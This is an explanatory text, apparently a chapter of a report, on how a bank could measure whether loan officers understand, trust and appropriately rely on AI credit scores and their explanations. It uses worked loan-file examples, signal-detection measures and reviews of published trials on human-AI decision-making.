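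When the answers to two statements have equal variance, alpha is 2r / (1 + r), where r is their correlation. An alpha of 0.11 therefore means a correlation of only about 0.06. Knowing what a process does is different from knowing how it works, and half of the descriptions involved a model that nobody could inspect. Participants could reasonably agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. A bank that averaged the two answers would lose this distinction.

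A high alpha doesn't prove a scale measures understanding either. In *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), 44 cardiology residents and specialists read heart traces with help from a simulated AI system and rated its written explanations for comprehensibility, appropriateness and utility. Alpha was 0.93, and the three ratings correlated at between 0.80 and 0.86. Appropriateness was supposed to cover correctness, and 40% of the explanations were wrong or not fully relevant. A clear explanation can be wrong, so ratings this similar suggest the doctors were largely reporting one general impression. However, the researchers point out that some correlation is natural, because nobody can use an explanation they can't comprehend.

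### A minimum set of tests

For a credit score, a reasonable minimum is the five questions about its meaning, ten counterfactual questions and a few files that the model gets badly wrong. Forward simulation is worth adding if officers have to tell customers what to expect before the score is available. The bank should randomly assign officers to screens with or without the explanation, and collect any ratings after the tests, when officers have a better idea of what they don't know.

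Some counterfactual questions should involve changes that take an applicant across the threshold, and some should involve inputs that strengthen each other's effects. Asking what would happen if the earlier applicant with high debt and missed payments cleared her debt would do both, and it would identify officers who take her Shapley shares literally.

These tests are more reliable for evaluating a screen than for evaluating one officer. If an officer gets 12 of 20 questions right, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. Thirty officers answering 20 questions each would provide 600 answers and reduce the margin to about 4 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

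| Test | What the officer does | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about meaning | States what the score means and what the bank does with it | Whether she knows what raises or lowers it |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts the new score after a change to the file | Whether she would notice that the original score is wrong |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the score from the file alone | Whether she understands the model or merely shares its view of the applicant, unless the test includes files where the two differ |
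| Files with known errors | Gives her own estimate after seeing a score that is badly wrong | Kinds of error that the bank hasn't discovered, and lapses of attention in ordinary work |
| Ratings after the tests | Reports how well she thinks she understands | How well she does understand |

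## Measuring credibility, trust and reliance

A bank officer who fully understands a score may still wrongly follow or reject it. The bank can ask its officers how much they believe and trust the score, or it can record what they do with it, but their answers often don't match their actions.

### Asking people whether they believe an output

Researchers who study news have measured perceived credibility for decades. In *Measuring message credibility* (2016), Appelman and Sundar tested a scale on which readers rate how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a piece of content. An officer could rate a score of 0.32 on this scale, but "authentic" hardly fits a number, and she could judge its accuracy only by how plausible it looked.

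*Believing in Credibility Measures*, a review of 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018, found no consensus on what credibility is or how to measure it. Most of the studies distinguished the credibility of the source, the medium and the message, but their scales didn't keep the three separate. A bank needs to measure them separately, because a loan officer may respect the vendor of its credit scoring software, dislike such software in general, and find a particular score convincing.

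Credibility can also pass from a source to a message that doesn't deserve it. Vaccari et al. (2025), in *Credibility as a double edged sword*, showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages attributed to BBC News or to no source. The BBC label made the messages more credible. People's responses to false messages with the label were statistically indistinguishable from their responses to true ones.

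Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, explain such effects with a theory from communication research in which people examine content carefully if they have the motivation and ability, and otherwise use rules of thumb triggered by surface cues. The 2,500 people in a survey by Fogg mentioned "design look" more often than any other cue when judging websites. In focus groups run by Metzger and colleagues, people judged websites by whether they recognised the name, whether others recommended the site, and whether other sites agreed.

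A vendor's logo or a colleague's recommendation on a loan officer's screen could also increase the officer's trust in the system. So could an explanation the officer doesn't read, if its presence is reassuring. Liao and Sundar recommend cues that take a developer money or effort to produce, since dishonest vendors will find them harder to fake. A report from an independent tester would qualify, but a badge reading "trustworthy AI" would not.

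### Trust questionnaires

Jian and colleagues (2000) developed one of the most widely used trust scales in automation research. According to Ashoori and Weisz, it covers fidelity, loyalty, reliability, security, integrity and familiarity. Hoffman and colleagues objected that some of these qualities make little sense for a machine. It isn't clear, for instance, what it would mean for a credit model to act with integrity.

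Ashoori and Weisz's study shows that the mere promise of evidence can raise trust ratings. Its 320 participants rated ways of using AI to decide on a prison sentence or a meal plan. They gave higher ratings when the description said that people could inspect the model, or that information about its training and testing would be available, even though they never saw a model or any of the information. A vendor's brochure could presumably raise trust in the same way.

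Trust ratings are also only loosely related to behaviour. In an experiment by Sun, the correlation between people's trust ratings and how often they followed a system's advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. People tended to trust the system slightly less if they used the underlying evidence in their decisions, and slightly more if they used its explanations. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low trust rating may therefore come from an officer who is rightly checking the system's claims.

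Trust ratings can stay the same while behaviour changes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with deceptive hotel reviews that Buijsman cites. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 among people who saw only the model's advice and 4.40 among those who also saw explanations. But those shown explanations were more likely to switch to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong.

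### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the model's. It includes cases where the person would have made the same decision anyway. The switch fraction excludes these by measuring only the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer.

If people give numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far they move towards the advice:

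weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, sees a score of 32%, and settles on 26%. The weight of advice is (26 − 20) / (32 − 20), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it. It falls below 0 if she moves away from the score, exceeds 1 if she moves past it, and is undefined if her first estimate equals the score. An average of 0.5 could mean that every officer moves halfway to the score, or that half adopt it and half ignore it, so the bank should also look at individual weights.

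The best weight depends on how accurate the officer and the model are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

v(officer) / (v(officer) + v(model))

where v is the variance of each one's errors. For example, if the officer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the model's 5, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. In practice, both work from much of the same file and will often make the same mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

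A loan officer can score highly on measures of credibility, trust and reliance while following bad advice from an AI system. To find out whether her reliance is appropriate, the bank has to know when the advice was right.

### One hundred loan files

Suppose a bank gives an officer 100 closed files on loans it granted, so it knows which borrowers repaid. For each file, she decides whether she would have lent, sees the model's recommendation, and decides again. The bank then repeats the test with explanations on another 100 files, and her first decisions and the model's recommendations are each right as often as they were in the first test. She never changes a decision that the model agrees with.

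| Who was right at first | Files | Right final decisions without explanations | Right final decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and model | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the model | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Only the officer | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 78 |

The officer would have been right in 70 files on her own. Advice raises this to 75, and advice with explanations to 78.

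Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the files where either the officer's first decision or the model's answer was right, but not both. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the officer switches to the model's answer when she was wrong and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her decision when she was right and the model was wrong. Explanations raise her relative AI reliance from 11 of 22 files (50%) to 18 of 22 (82%), but lower her relative self-reliance from 6 of 12 (50%) to 2 of 12 (17%).

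A vendor could truthfully advertise the higher accuracy and the first of these changes. But when the officer sees explanations, she switches to wrong advice 83% of the time, about as often as she switches to right advice. She has become more willing to follow the model but no better at telling when it is right.

Her accuracy still rises, because the model is right more often than she is when they disagree. If she switched to the model's answer at random in a share s of disagreements, her expected accuracy in percent would be 70 + 10s. That is 75% if she switches half the time and about 78% if she switches 82% of the time, which matches her results. Anything else that made her follow the model more often, such as an order from her manager, would probably have raised her accuracy as much as the explanations did.

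The model alone would have been right in 80 files. An officer can do better than the model only if she is right more often than wrong when she overrules it. Without explanations, she was right in 6 of the 17 files where she overruled it, and with explanations, in 2 of 6. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the model together do better than either alone, so by that standard her reliance was not appropriate with or without explanations.

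Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, whatever they cost. Compared with the first test, the officer gets seven more files right because she switches to correct advice, and four more wrong because she switches to wrong advice. Suppose the seven are good customers she would otherwise have refused, and the four are borrowers who default. At the earlier figures of 1,500 euros earned on a good loan and 4,500 lost on a bad one, the bank gains 10,500 euros and loses 18,000, so the explanations raise accuracy by three points but leave the bank 7,500 euros worse off.

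In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the most important features, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but cautions that these increases aren't evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

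### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to recognise something from her readiness to say that it is there. Psychologists apply it to tasks such as spotting tumours on scans, where a doctor who reports a tumour in every patient will miss none, even if she cannot tell which scans show one. Here, the officer has to recognise correct advice. Switching to correct advice is a hit, and switching to wrong advice is a false alarm.

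Her sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell right advice from wrong. Her criterion, c, is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and is negative if she leans towards following the model.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
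|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| With explanations | 82% | 83% | −0.06 | −0.94 | 78% |
| A more discerning officer | 50% | 17% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 79% |

Explanations shift the officer's criterion but leave her sensitivity near zero. The more discerning officer in the last row switches to the model's answer in 11 of the 22 files where the model is right and in 2 of the 12 where it is wrong. She follows the model in 38% of disagreements, less than half as often as the officer with explanations, but makes slightly better decisions. If the bank rewarded officers for agreeing with the score, it would rank her last.

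Signal detection also changes how to read the hotel-review experiment. Participants who saw advice without explanations switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.04, or almost no ability to tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues took these participants' relative self-reliance of about 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but someone who ignores all advice would score 100% without recognising any of it as wrong.

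The experiment's design also explains why advice slightly lowered their accuracy. The model was usually right, but the researchers had chosen the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Someone who starts at 55.5% accuracy and switches at random in 29% of disagreements with such advice would lose 0.29 × 5.5, or 1.6 percentage points, which matches the observed drop. The group that saw explanations did somewhat better than random switching would predict.

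Including so many wrong answers makes the estimate of relative self-reliance more precise. In the loan example, relative self-reliance with explanations depends on only 12 files, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 45%. A bank can narrow the interval by adding files that the model gets wrong or by testing more officers. If it adds such files, the officers' overall accuracy in the test will no longer predict their accuracy at work, and they may learn to distrust the model more than they should.

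### How well a rational decision-maker would have done

The usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory conclusions. When the officer sees explanations, she does worse than the model, which suggests she should follow it more. But ten of her mistakes come from switching to the model's wrong advice, which suggests she should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to resolve this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

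This ideal decision-maker chooses between the officer's first answer and the model's. She doesn't know which is right, but she knows how often each is right for files like the one in front of her. Suppose 17 of the 34 disagreements involve a fact the model has no input for, such as a new job. In these, the officer is right 10 times and the model 7 times. In the other 17, the officer is right twice and the model 15 times. The ideal decision-maker keeps the officer's answer in the first group and follows the model in the second. She gets 25 disagreements right, and with the 58 files on which both were right, she scores 83.

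Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements between a person and a model in which the person follows the model. They calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could achieve if she had to follow the model as often as the real person did. This lets them divide the real person's shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

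| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Better of officer alone and model alone | 80 | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 83 | 83 |
| Officer's reliance level | 50% | 82% |
| Ideal decision-maker held to that level | 83 | 81 |
| Officer's actual score | 75 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 2 |
| Discrimination loss | 8 | 3 |

Without explanations, the officer follows the model exactly as often as she should, but loses eight points by following it on the wrong files. Telling her to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not solve the problem. She needs to know that the model is weak on files containing facts it can't use.

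In the second column, discrimination loss falls from 8 points to 3, although the officer's d′ does not improve. This happens because someone who follows nearly all advice has few chances to choose the wrong files, and an officer who always followed the model would have no discrimination loss. Reliance loss rises although her decisions get better, because it is measured against an ideal level of 50%, which suits someone who can tell the files apart. An officer who can't would do best to follow the model every time and score 80. Because both losses can mislead, a bank should also calculate d′.

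Guo and colleagues express both losses as multiples of the gap between the first two rows of scores, which is three points here. The size of this gap also shows whether a test was worth running. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, the model was so much better than people at spotting deceptive reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from human judgment. Participants therefore had almost no chance to do better than the model.

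In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't improved results because they made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the model too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the model is more likely to be right than the person. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see when the model is likely to be right, not only how it reached its answer.

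The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much we assume the ideal decision-maker could learn from a case. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect gave the ideal decision-maker the right answer whenever a case was unlike any other, which makes real people look worse by comparison. They also ran a more cautious analysis that grouped similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. Their method covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply to an officer who revises her estimate from 20% to 26%.

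### Recording the first judgment

To calculate relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance or Guo and colleagues' losses, the bank must know what the officer would have decided without the model. In the test without explanations, her final decisions match the model's advice in 69 of the 80 files where the advice is right, or 86%. She had already reached the right answer in 58 of those 69, so the advice could have improved her decision in only 11. Her final decisions also match wrong advice in 14 files, but in 8 of them she would have made the same mistake alone.

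Asking people to make their own judgment first can change how they use a model's advice. Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the model's recommendation together with the case, and others made their own prediction first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who predicted first followed the model at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

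If a bank tests officers this way but shows them the score immediately in their daily work, it has tested a different procedure from the one they use. It can check how much this matters by randomly assigning some officers to see the score from the start and comparing the two groups' final accuracy. In a worked example, Guo and colleagues instead have people judge every case alone and then go through all the cases again with advice. This prevents the advice from influencing any of the first judgments, but it takes longer, and people may do better the second time just because they have seen the cases before.

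The bank can also have officers record a provisional decision on every file as part of their job, which would give it a continuous record of how they use the score.

### What researchers measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior and found no agreed metric. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. Twenty recorded a first judgment in at least part of the study.

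The review groups the experiments by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional definition, which is based only on whether people's final decisions follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task, this is the same as measuring accuracy. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two followed Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether a system's influence helps or harms people's decisions and also count the cases where person and model agreed from the start.

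Even studies that use the same word may not measure the same thing. Over-reliance in the loan example could be any of these figures:

| How to calculate over-reliance | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Switches to wrong advice, out of files where only the officer was right | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
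| Switches to wrong advice, out of all initial disagreements | 6 of 34 (18%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

The last of these is the formula in the review's appendix. The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in its formula for weight of advice, so using that version would give incorrect values.

The people in the experiments are a more serious limitation for a bank. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly recruited online, and seven used a simulated system instead of a real model. Most of the 22 measured reliance at a single point in time, although an officer's reliance may change over months as she sees the model succeed and fail. The metrics also assume that each case has one right answer, which often isn't true of text from a language model.

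Until researchers agree on a metric, a bank should ask vendors for raw counts. For each version of the screen, it needs the cases grouped by who was right at first (both the model and the person, only the model, only the person, or neither), with the number of cases in each group and the number that ended in a right decision. The bank can use those eight numbers to calculate d′ and every version of over-reliance in the table. It should also ask who the participants were and how the vendor chose the cases.

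## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

Officers who see a score with a list of reasons will probably decide better than officers who see neither, because the score itself helps. To find out what the reasons add, a trial has to give one group the score alone and another group the same score with reasons.

In many trials that seemed to favour explanations, the model was far more accurate than the participants. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such results and found none in which people with explained advice did better than the model alone. In an experiment on deceptive reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with explained advice, but the model was right 87% of the time. People may have improved simply by following the model more often, as in the example of the 100 loan files.

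### When people and the model are about equally good

Bansal and colleagues therefore used a model about as accurate as the people it assisted. They recruited 1,626 participants online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For law school questions, they were short written arguments.

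People who were shown only the model's answer and its confidence figure did better than either people or the model alone, which researchers call complementary performance. On beer reviews, they reached 89% accuracy, against 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. Accuracy was 88% when explanations of the model's answer were added, and explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

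The averages combine effects in opposite directions. Explaining the model's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when that answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy on beer reviews and law school questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to discount its advice.

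They also tried giving arguments for two answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those cases, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Someone who doubts the model still has to find a better answer. Explanations by a human expert didn't raise accuracy either. But on beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw them called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

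### Clinicians and wrong advice

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent this problem. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues described earlier, clinicians chose antidepressants less well when the model's recommendation was wrong, even though it came with a justification. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of a systematically biased model, where they should have been especially useful. The explanations showed which regions of an image the model had relied on, but did not protect clinicians from its bias.

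Confidence scores can mislead clinicians too. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with a model that was 81% accurate. The clinicians first worked alone, then received a suggested diagnosis, then probabilities, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally locations marked with high or low confidence. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the model too much, which reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of each kind of explanation from the effects of practice or fatigue.

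### Results across many trials

Schemmer and colleagues pooled earlier trials in a 2022 meta-analysis and found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) compared people working with AI to whichever of the two performed better alone. On average, the combination performed worse, and providing explanations made no clear difference.

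Small trials can easily miss a modest benefit from explanations, but large trials have also found none. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's. Some also saw a chart of which facts influenced the model's estimates in general, and others saw a chart of which facts influenced its estimate for that couple. Neither chart measurably reduced participants' errors. The confidence intervals make an average improvement of more than about 0.17 standard deviations unlikely.

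### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from experiments in which people do tasks similar to their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in 200 images of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from a model. Half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, which colours the areas that the model flagged as suspicious or that most influenced its score.

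About 14% of the images in each set showed a defect or lesion, so someone who called every image normal would have been right about 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on normal images and their accuracy on abnormal ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
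|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps helped factory workers follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones, without slowing them down. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73% of the workers with heatmaps did better than that.

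The radiologists' results are less clear. Those with heatmaps followed correct predictions about 10 percentage points more often, but also followed wrong ones 7 points more often. They found no more lesions than the other radiologists. Their whole gain came from the 43 normal X-rays, where, judging from the figures, the average number of false alarms fell from about 14 to 10.

Whether these radiologists did better than the model depends on the measure. The model's balanced accuracy was 82.2%, slightly below theirs. But its ordinary accuracy was 90% (45 of the 50 X-rays), compared with about 79% for radiologists with heatmaps and about 71% for those without. The model missed two of the seven lesions, while the average radiologist missed fewer than one. A hospital that considers a missed lesion much worse than a false alarm would have good reason to prefer the radiologists.

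The model was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so the figures for overruling it depend on very few cases. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations added just 1.5 points. They suggest the gain was small because participants had also seen systematically biased models, which may have lowered their trust.

### Revealing the prediction before the explanation

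Another way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to show it after the prediction and record what people do at each stage. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, giving 27 students up to 16 visual puzzles each. For each puzzle, students chose the panel they thought completed the pattern in a grid of shapes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the model's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change their answer again.

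| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. A bank that asked its officers how sure they felt after each stage would conclude that only the explanation had helped. Explanations also did not help students recover from wrong predictions. In those cases, students were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation.

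The design may put explanations at a disadvantage, because the students had already decided twice before reading one. In a follow-up experiment, 100 students therefore saw the prediction and any explanation at the same time. Their accuracy was 25% without help and between 54% and 61% with the model. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities for each answer made no significant difference, but with only 20 students in each group, Cohen and colleagues could have missed a moderate benefit.

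### More reliance without better decisions

A language model can make any prediction sound convincing, which might lead people to rely on it too much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether people earned above a certain income and whether students would pass a course, and explain its predictions in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. A quarter of the 320 participants saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw one of these kinds of explanation.

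Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the increase was not significant with either persuasive version. Exaggerated language may have made participants suspicious. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, so it didn't improve accuracy. A bank therefore can't prevent overreliance just by telling a language model to write in a neutral tone.

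*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reasons why explanations might increase overreliance. An explanation makes a system seem more transparent, which may lead people to regard it as more competent. They may also see the system, rather than themselves, as responsible for the result.

Matschak and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing a model's advice, and about half also saw an explanation based on Shapley values. The researchers altered some of the data so that the model was right only half the time. On average, participants changed 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones, so the advice made their decisions slightly worse.

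People who found the model more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with switching to wrong advice more often. Among people with similar trust and views about responsibility, those who found the model more transparent switched to wrong advice less often. Seeing how a system works may therefore help people notice its mistakes but also create trust that makes them less likely to notice them.

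This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Matschak and colleagues randomised only who saw explanations. They used a questionnaire after the task to measure whether people found the model transparent, trusted it and held it responsible, and by then people who had followed the model may have wanted to justify doing so. The correlation between seeing an explanation and switching to wrong advice was only 0.105. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.24, so the explanations may have had no effect.

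### Checking an answer instead of finding it

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. This hypothesis would explain why most explanations fail and a few succeed.

Suppose a model predicts that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can either believe the prediction or solve the maze herself. If the model draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of this kind and found that they helped once they made checking easier than solving. Many mathematical problems also have solutions that are easier to check than to find. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no connected points match can take a very long time, but checking a proposed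 colouring takes only one look at each connection.

If a person can always tell whether the model's answer is right, she can accept the right answers and work out the others herself. When the model is right with probability a and she is right with probability h, her accuracy becomes

a + (1 − a) × h

assuming that she does as well as usual on the cases the model gets wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that is right only 10% of the time. It would still raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. In the earlier example of 100 loan files, the officer was right on 78 after seeing explanations. If she had been able to verify the advice, she would have been right on 92, all except the eight files where she and the model were both wrong.

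Checking a model's explanation can often confirm its answer but not refute it. If the model's route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another route may still reach the exit. What a person needs to check also depends on the question. A route to one exit can show that the exit is reachable, but to verify that it is the nearest of three, a person needs the shortest routes to all three.

People can rarely verify an AI's answer from a list of the inputs that mattered most to it. Praise at the start of a film review is a sensible reason to call the review positive, but the reviewer may call the film terrible in the last sentence. A bad reason doesn't prove the answer wrong, so a person who notices one still has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Faithfulness still matters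 to an applicant who contests a refusal.

Nobody can verify a forecast at the time of the decision. Fok and Weld point out that two loan applicants with identical files may get the same prediction, even though one later repays and the other defaults. On this hypothesis, explanations would help a loan officer catch errors in the file but would otherwise do little to improve her decisions.

### Which results fit

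Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanations let people verify the model's advice, people given advice with explanations did better than both people alone and the model alone. This was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with advice without explanations.

This is weaker support than it seems, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes, a trivia game, is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies where the model would have done better alone.

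Later trials are a fairer test.

| Trial | Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Effect of the explanation | Does it fit the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, second dates | No, it is a forecast | No measurable gain | Yes |
| Marusich and colleagues, incomes and grades | No | No gain in accuracy | Yes |
| Matschak and colleagues, car prices | Hardly, because it shows what influenced the model and not what buyers pay | No clear change in right or wrong switches | Yes |
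| Senoner and colleagues, circuit boards | Largely, by comparing the marked spot with a picture of a faultless board | Balanced accuracy up 7.7 points | Yes |
| Senoner and colleagues, chest X-rays | Partly | Balanced accuracy up 4.7 points, but fewer wrong predictions overruled | Only partly |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | In principle, if the text states the right pattern | No gain beyond the prediction | Not clearly |
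| Cohen and colleagues, law school questions | Partly, by checking the argument against the question | Accuracy up 24 points | Probably |

The chest X-rays are a problem for the hypothesis because the benefit came from normal images. A heatmap can point a radiologist to a suspicious spot, but it can't show that the rest of the lung is healthy. The heatmaps may therefore have made radiologists more willing to accept the model's classification of an image as normal without giving them a better way to check it. This helped because the model was usually right. The chest radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed could check a marked spot better because they could scroll through the neighbouring sections of a CT scan.

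Answers to the visual puzzles should have been easy to verify, since anyone who is told the pattern can check it against the grid. Yet students who read written explanations recovered from only 16% of the model's errors, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Poor explanations may explain this, because the model that wrote them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, and Cohen and colleagues had to give it the counts for some puzzles.

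In their law school experiment, 80 students each answered ten questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5, six of which were right and four wrong. Students who saw only the predictions answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, while those who also read ChatGPT-5's explanations answered 72.5% correctly. Students with explanations followed more of its correct answers (89% versus 63%) and corrected more of its errors (48% versus 28%). Useful explanations should produce both effects, although even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the errors.

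Each group in Cohen and colleagues' study had only 20 students, and no group worked without the model, so we can't tell whether the explanations produced complementary performance. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests that one of them is a misprint.

One group of students in this experiment saw the expert explanations that had failed in Bansal and colleagues' trial. They were right 55.5% of the time, significantly less often than students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations. Whether an explanation helps therefore doesn't depend only on the kind of task. The way ChatGPT-5 set out its arguments may have made flaws easier to find, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

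To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to run a check before the main trial to measure how easy an answer is to verify. They could show one group of people the answers with explanations, ask only whether each answer is right, and record the group's accuracy and speed. They could then see whether the explanations that did best in this check also led a second group to the best decisions.

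### Novices, low stakes and chosen error rates

Most participants in these trials were students or people recruited online. Depending on the task, novices may lack the knowledge to use an explanation. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board experiment with people who had no factory experience, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points among workers. Beginners can compare two pictures, as that task required, but they can't judge whether the reasons listed for a loan refusal make financial sense.

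The stakes were also low. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correctly judged review, plus a bonus for high accuracy. The radiologists received the same fee whatever they answered, and their answers affected no patients. Loan officers have more reason to read an explanation carefully, but less time and more fear of blame, so a bank can't assume that its own staff would get better or worse results.

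Researchers also choose how often the model is wrong, and this can decide whether an explanation appears to help. In a yes-or-no task, the change in accuracy is

p × r − (1 − p) × w

where p is the share of predictions that are right, r is the increase in how often people follow right predictions, and w is the increase in how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose an explanation makes people follow all advice 10 points more often, without helping them to tell right from wrong. With a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 points. With a model that is right half the time, as in the car-price experiment, it doesn't change at all.

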